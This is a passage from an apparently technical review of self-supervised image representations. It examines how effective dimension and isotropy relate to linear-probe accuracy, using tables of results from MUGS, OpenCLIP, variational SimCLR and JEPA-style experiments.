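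The link with usability follows from an earlier theory by Dubois and colleagues. If training groups images into C clusters, a linear probe can learn every possible labelling of the clusters only if they span C − 1 dimensions. In the earlier example of ten classes spaced evenly around a circle, two dimensions were enough to identify each class. But if the task is to separate alternate classes around the circle, the best straight line gets only six of the ten right. If the classes spanned nine dimensions, a probe could learn any such grouping. Garrido and colleagues call a high rank necessary in this sense.

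The estimation error becomes apparent when labels are scarce. Dubois and colleagues took representations of different lengths from each of two published vision transformers, one trained with the MUGS method and the other an open version of CLIP.

| Encoder | Coordinates | All labels | 1% of labels | 3 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUGS | 1,536 | 77.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% |
| MUGS | 384 | 77.0% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
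| OpenCLIP | 1,280 | 84.4% | 75.8% | 63.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 1,024 | 84.3% | 76.5% | 65.5% |

With all the labels, the longer vectors scored at most 0.3 points higher. With three labels per class, the shorter MUGS vector scored 8.3 points higher. The formula predicts this pattern, but the shorter vectors come from a different set of layers and so may differ in content as well as length.

Effective dimension also explains only part of the projector's benefit in this data. Networks with a linear projector had representations of significantly higher effective dimension than networks without one, but a nonlinear projector did not raise it significantly further. The nonlinear projector's advantage over the linear one must therefore come from something else. These results are statistical comparisons across published models, and Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of them, so unmeasured differences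 between the models could affect the results.

### Whether variance should be equal in every direction

Two representations can vary along the same number of directions and still differ in how evenly the variance is spread across them. A representation with equal variance in every direction is isotropic. LeJEPA uses a penalty that encourages isotropy because, according to Manna and colleagues' summary of Balestriero and LeCun (2025), unequal variances increase both the bias and the variance of probes trained on the representation.

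We can check the argument about bias on the running example. Suppose a later task depends on one principal direction, and nobody knows in advance which. If that direction has eigenvalue λ, a ridge probe with penalty κ misses a share (κ/(λ + κ))² of the answer's variance even with unlimited labels. For a penalty of 1, the next table compares the eigenvalues 16, 9, 4 and 1 with four eigenvalues of 7.5, which have the same total.

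| Direction the task depends on | Unequal variances | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Second | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Third | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| Fourth | 0.250 | 0.014 |
| Average | 0.076 | 0.014 |

On average, the unequal spectrum misses more than five times as much as the equal one. Any unequal spectrum with the same total also misses more on average, because the missed share rises faster as an eigenvalue shrinks than it falls as one grows. But if the task depends on the first direction, the unequal spectrum does about four times better. Its ridge effective dimension is also lower (3.14 against 3.53), so its estimation variance is lower. The case for isotropy therefore depends on not knowing anything about the downstream tasks.

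The argument about variance is weaker. Without a penalty, the expected squared error in the estimated weights is s²/n times the sum of 1/λ, and that sum is 1.42 for the unequal spectrum and 0.53 for the equal one. But a badly estimated weight on a weak direction multiplies a coordinate that hardly varies, so on new inputs of the same kind the two spectra have the same prediction error, about 4s²/n. The difference in weight error matters only when later inputs vary more along the weak directions than the labelled ones did.

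Isotropy also does not determine which factors the embeddings keep, and Kakati points out that LeJEPA's guarantee covers only how they are distributed. In the known-answer test, readability fell even though the projector's outputs had almost the maximum effective rank throughout. Isotropy at the projector's output also does not guarantee isotropy in the representation, which later tasks use.

Evidence from language models supports the opposite recommendation. Manna and colleagues cite Rudman and Eickhoff (2024), who trained language models with I-STAR, a regulariser that makes representations less isotropic. Performance improved, and the vectors formed clearer clusters and had a lower intrinsic dimension. Among pretrained vision models, lower intrinsic dimension also went with higher accuracy. These findings are compatible with the calculation above if the high-variance directions matched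 the tasks Rudman and Eickhoff tested. In that case, making all variances equal would weaken the directions that matter relative to the others.

### Training methods that raise the rank

If a higher effective dimension were good in itself, methods that raise it should improve accuracy consistently. Their results are mixed.

*Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) changes SimCLR so that the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate instead of a single vector. Training draws a random vector from this distribution, computes InfoNCE on it and adds a penalty that pulls every mean towards 0 and every variance towards 1. The spectrum of the 128-dimensional embeddings became flatter on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the number of dominant components nearly doubled on CIFAR-100.

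| Dataset | SimCLR | Variational SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.42% | 81.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.56% | 54.58% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 43.14% | 48.50% |
| STL-10 | 60.44% | 60.11% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.95% | 37.70% |

Accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points on three datasets and fell slightly on two. The paper describes the small losses as within experimental variation. When the same change was made to a version of contrastive learning that uses class labels, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 57.60% to 48.30%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

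The flatter spectrum may also be partly an artefact of random sampling. The paper computes the covariance from embeddings written as z, its symbol for the randomly drawn vectors. Random noise in all 128 directions flattens a spectrum by itself, as it did when Yadav added noise to a trained classifier. The classification results use the means, which contain no such noise, so the spectrum of the means would be the better comparison.

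The last-layer penalty of Manna and colleagues, which also works against collapse, gained at most 1.2 points.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues report the widest range of effective ranks. They trained small vision transformers on STL-10 with different combinations of three signals. The first compares whole images, using either the contrastive loss or positive pairs alone. The second predicts hidden patches, as JEPAs do. The third explicitly penalises collapse. They tried three such penalties: SIGReg, RDMReg (a related penalty with a different target distribution) and VCReg (which penalises low variance and correlated coordinates). The effective ranks are for the projector's 256-dimensional output.

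| Image comparison | Patch prediction | Penalty | Effective rank | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | No | None | 166.0 | 41.8% |
| Contrastive | No | SIGReg | 89.3 | 49.5% |
| Contrastive | Yes | None | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| Contrastive | Yes | SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| Contrastive | Yes | RDMReg | 109.8 | 55.1% |
| Contrastive | Yes | VCReg | 248.4 | 51.1% |
| Positive pairs only | Yes | None | 164.5 | 38.7% |
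| Positive pairs only | Yes | SIGReg | 9.4 | 49.2% |

Adding SIGReg to the contrastive runs roughly halved the effective rank but raised accuracy by 7.7 points without patch prediction and by 3.4 points with it. VCReg brought the rank close to its maximum of 256, but accuracy was 4 points lower than with SIGReg. Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between VCReg, which removes correlations between coordinates, and the patch predictor, which creates them.

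Among the runs with positive pairs only, the one with a rank of 9.4 was more than ten points more accurate than the one with a rank of 164.5. The table's figure of 164.5 is doubtful, because the paper also describes that run as having collapsed to a low rank. The last row is more informative. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues strengthened SIGReg in that set-up, the rank rose and accuracy fell. They suggest that a distribution with equal variance in every direction does not suit natural images.

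Across the paper's twelve combinations of signals, effective rank and accuracy have a Spearman correlation of 0.45, which is not statistically significant for so few runs. The networks are small, so the accuracies are low by current standards. The combinations also amount to different methods, which Garrido and colleagues advise against comparing by rank. But effective rank and accuracy also moved in opposite directions when a single set-up was changed. Predicting the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder, instead of the encoder's own output, lowered effective rank from 87.5 to 83.2 and raised accuracy from 55.0% to 57.5%.
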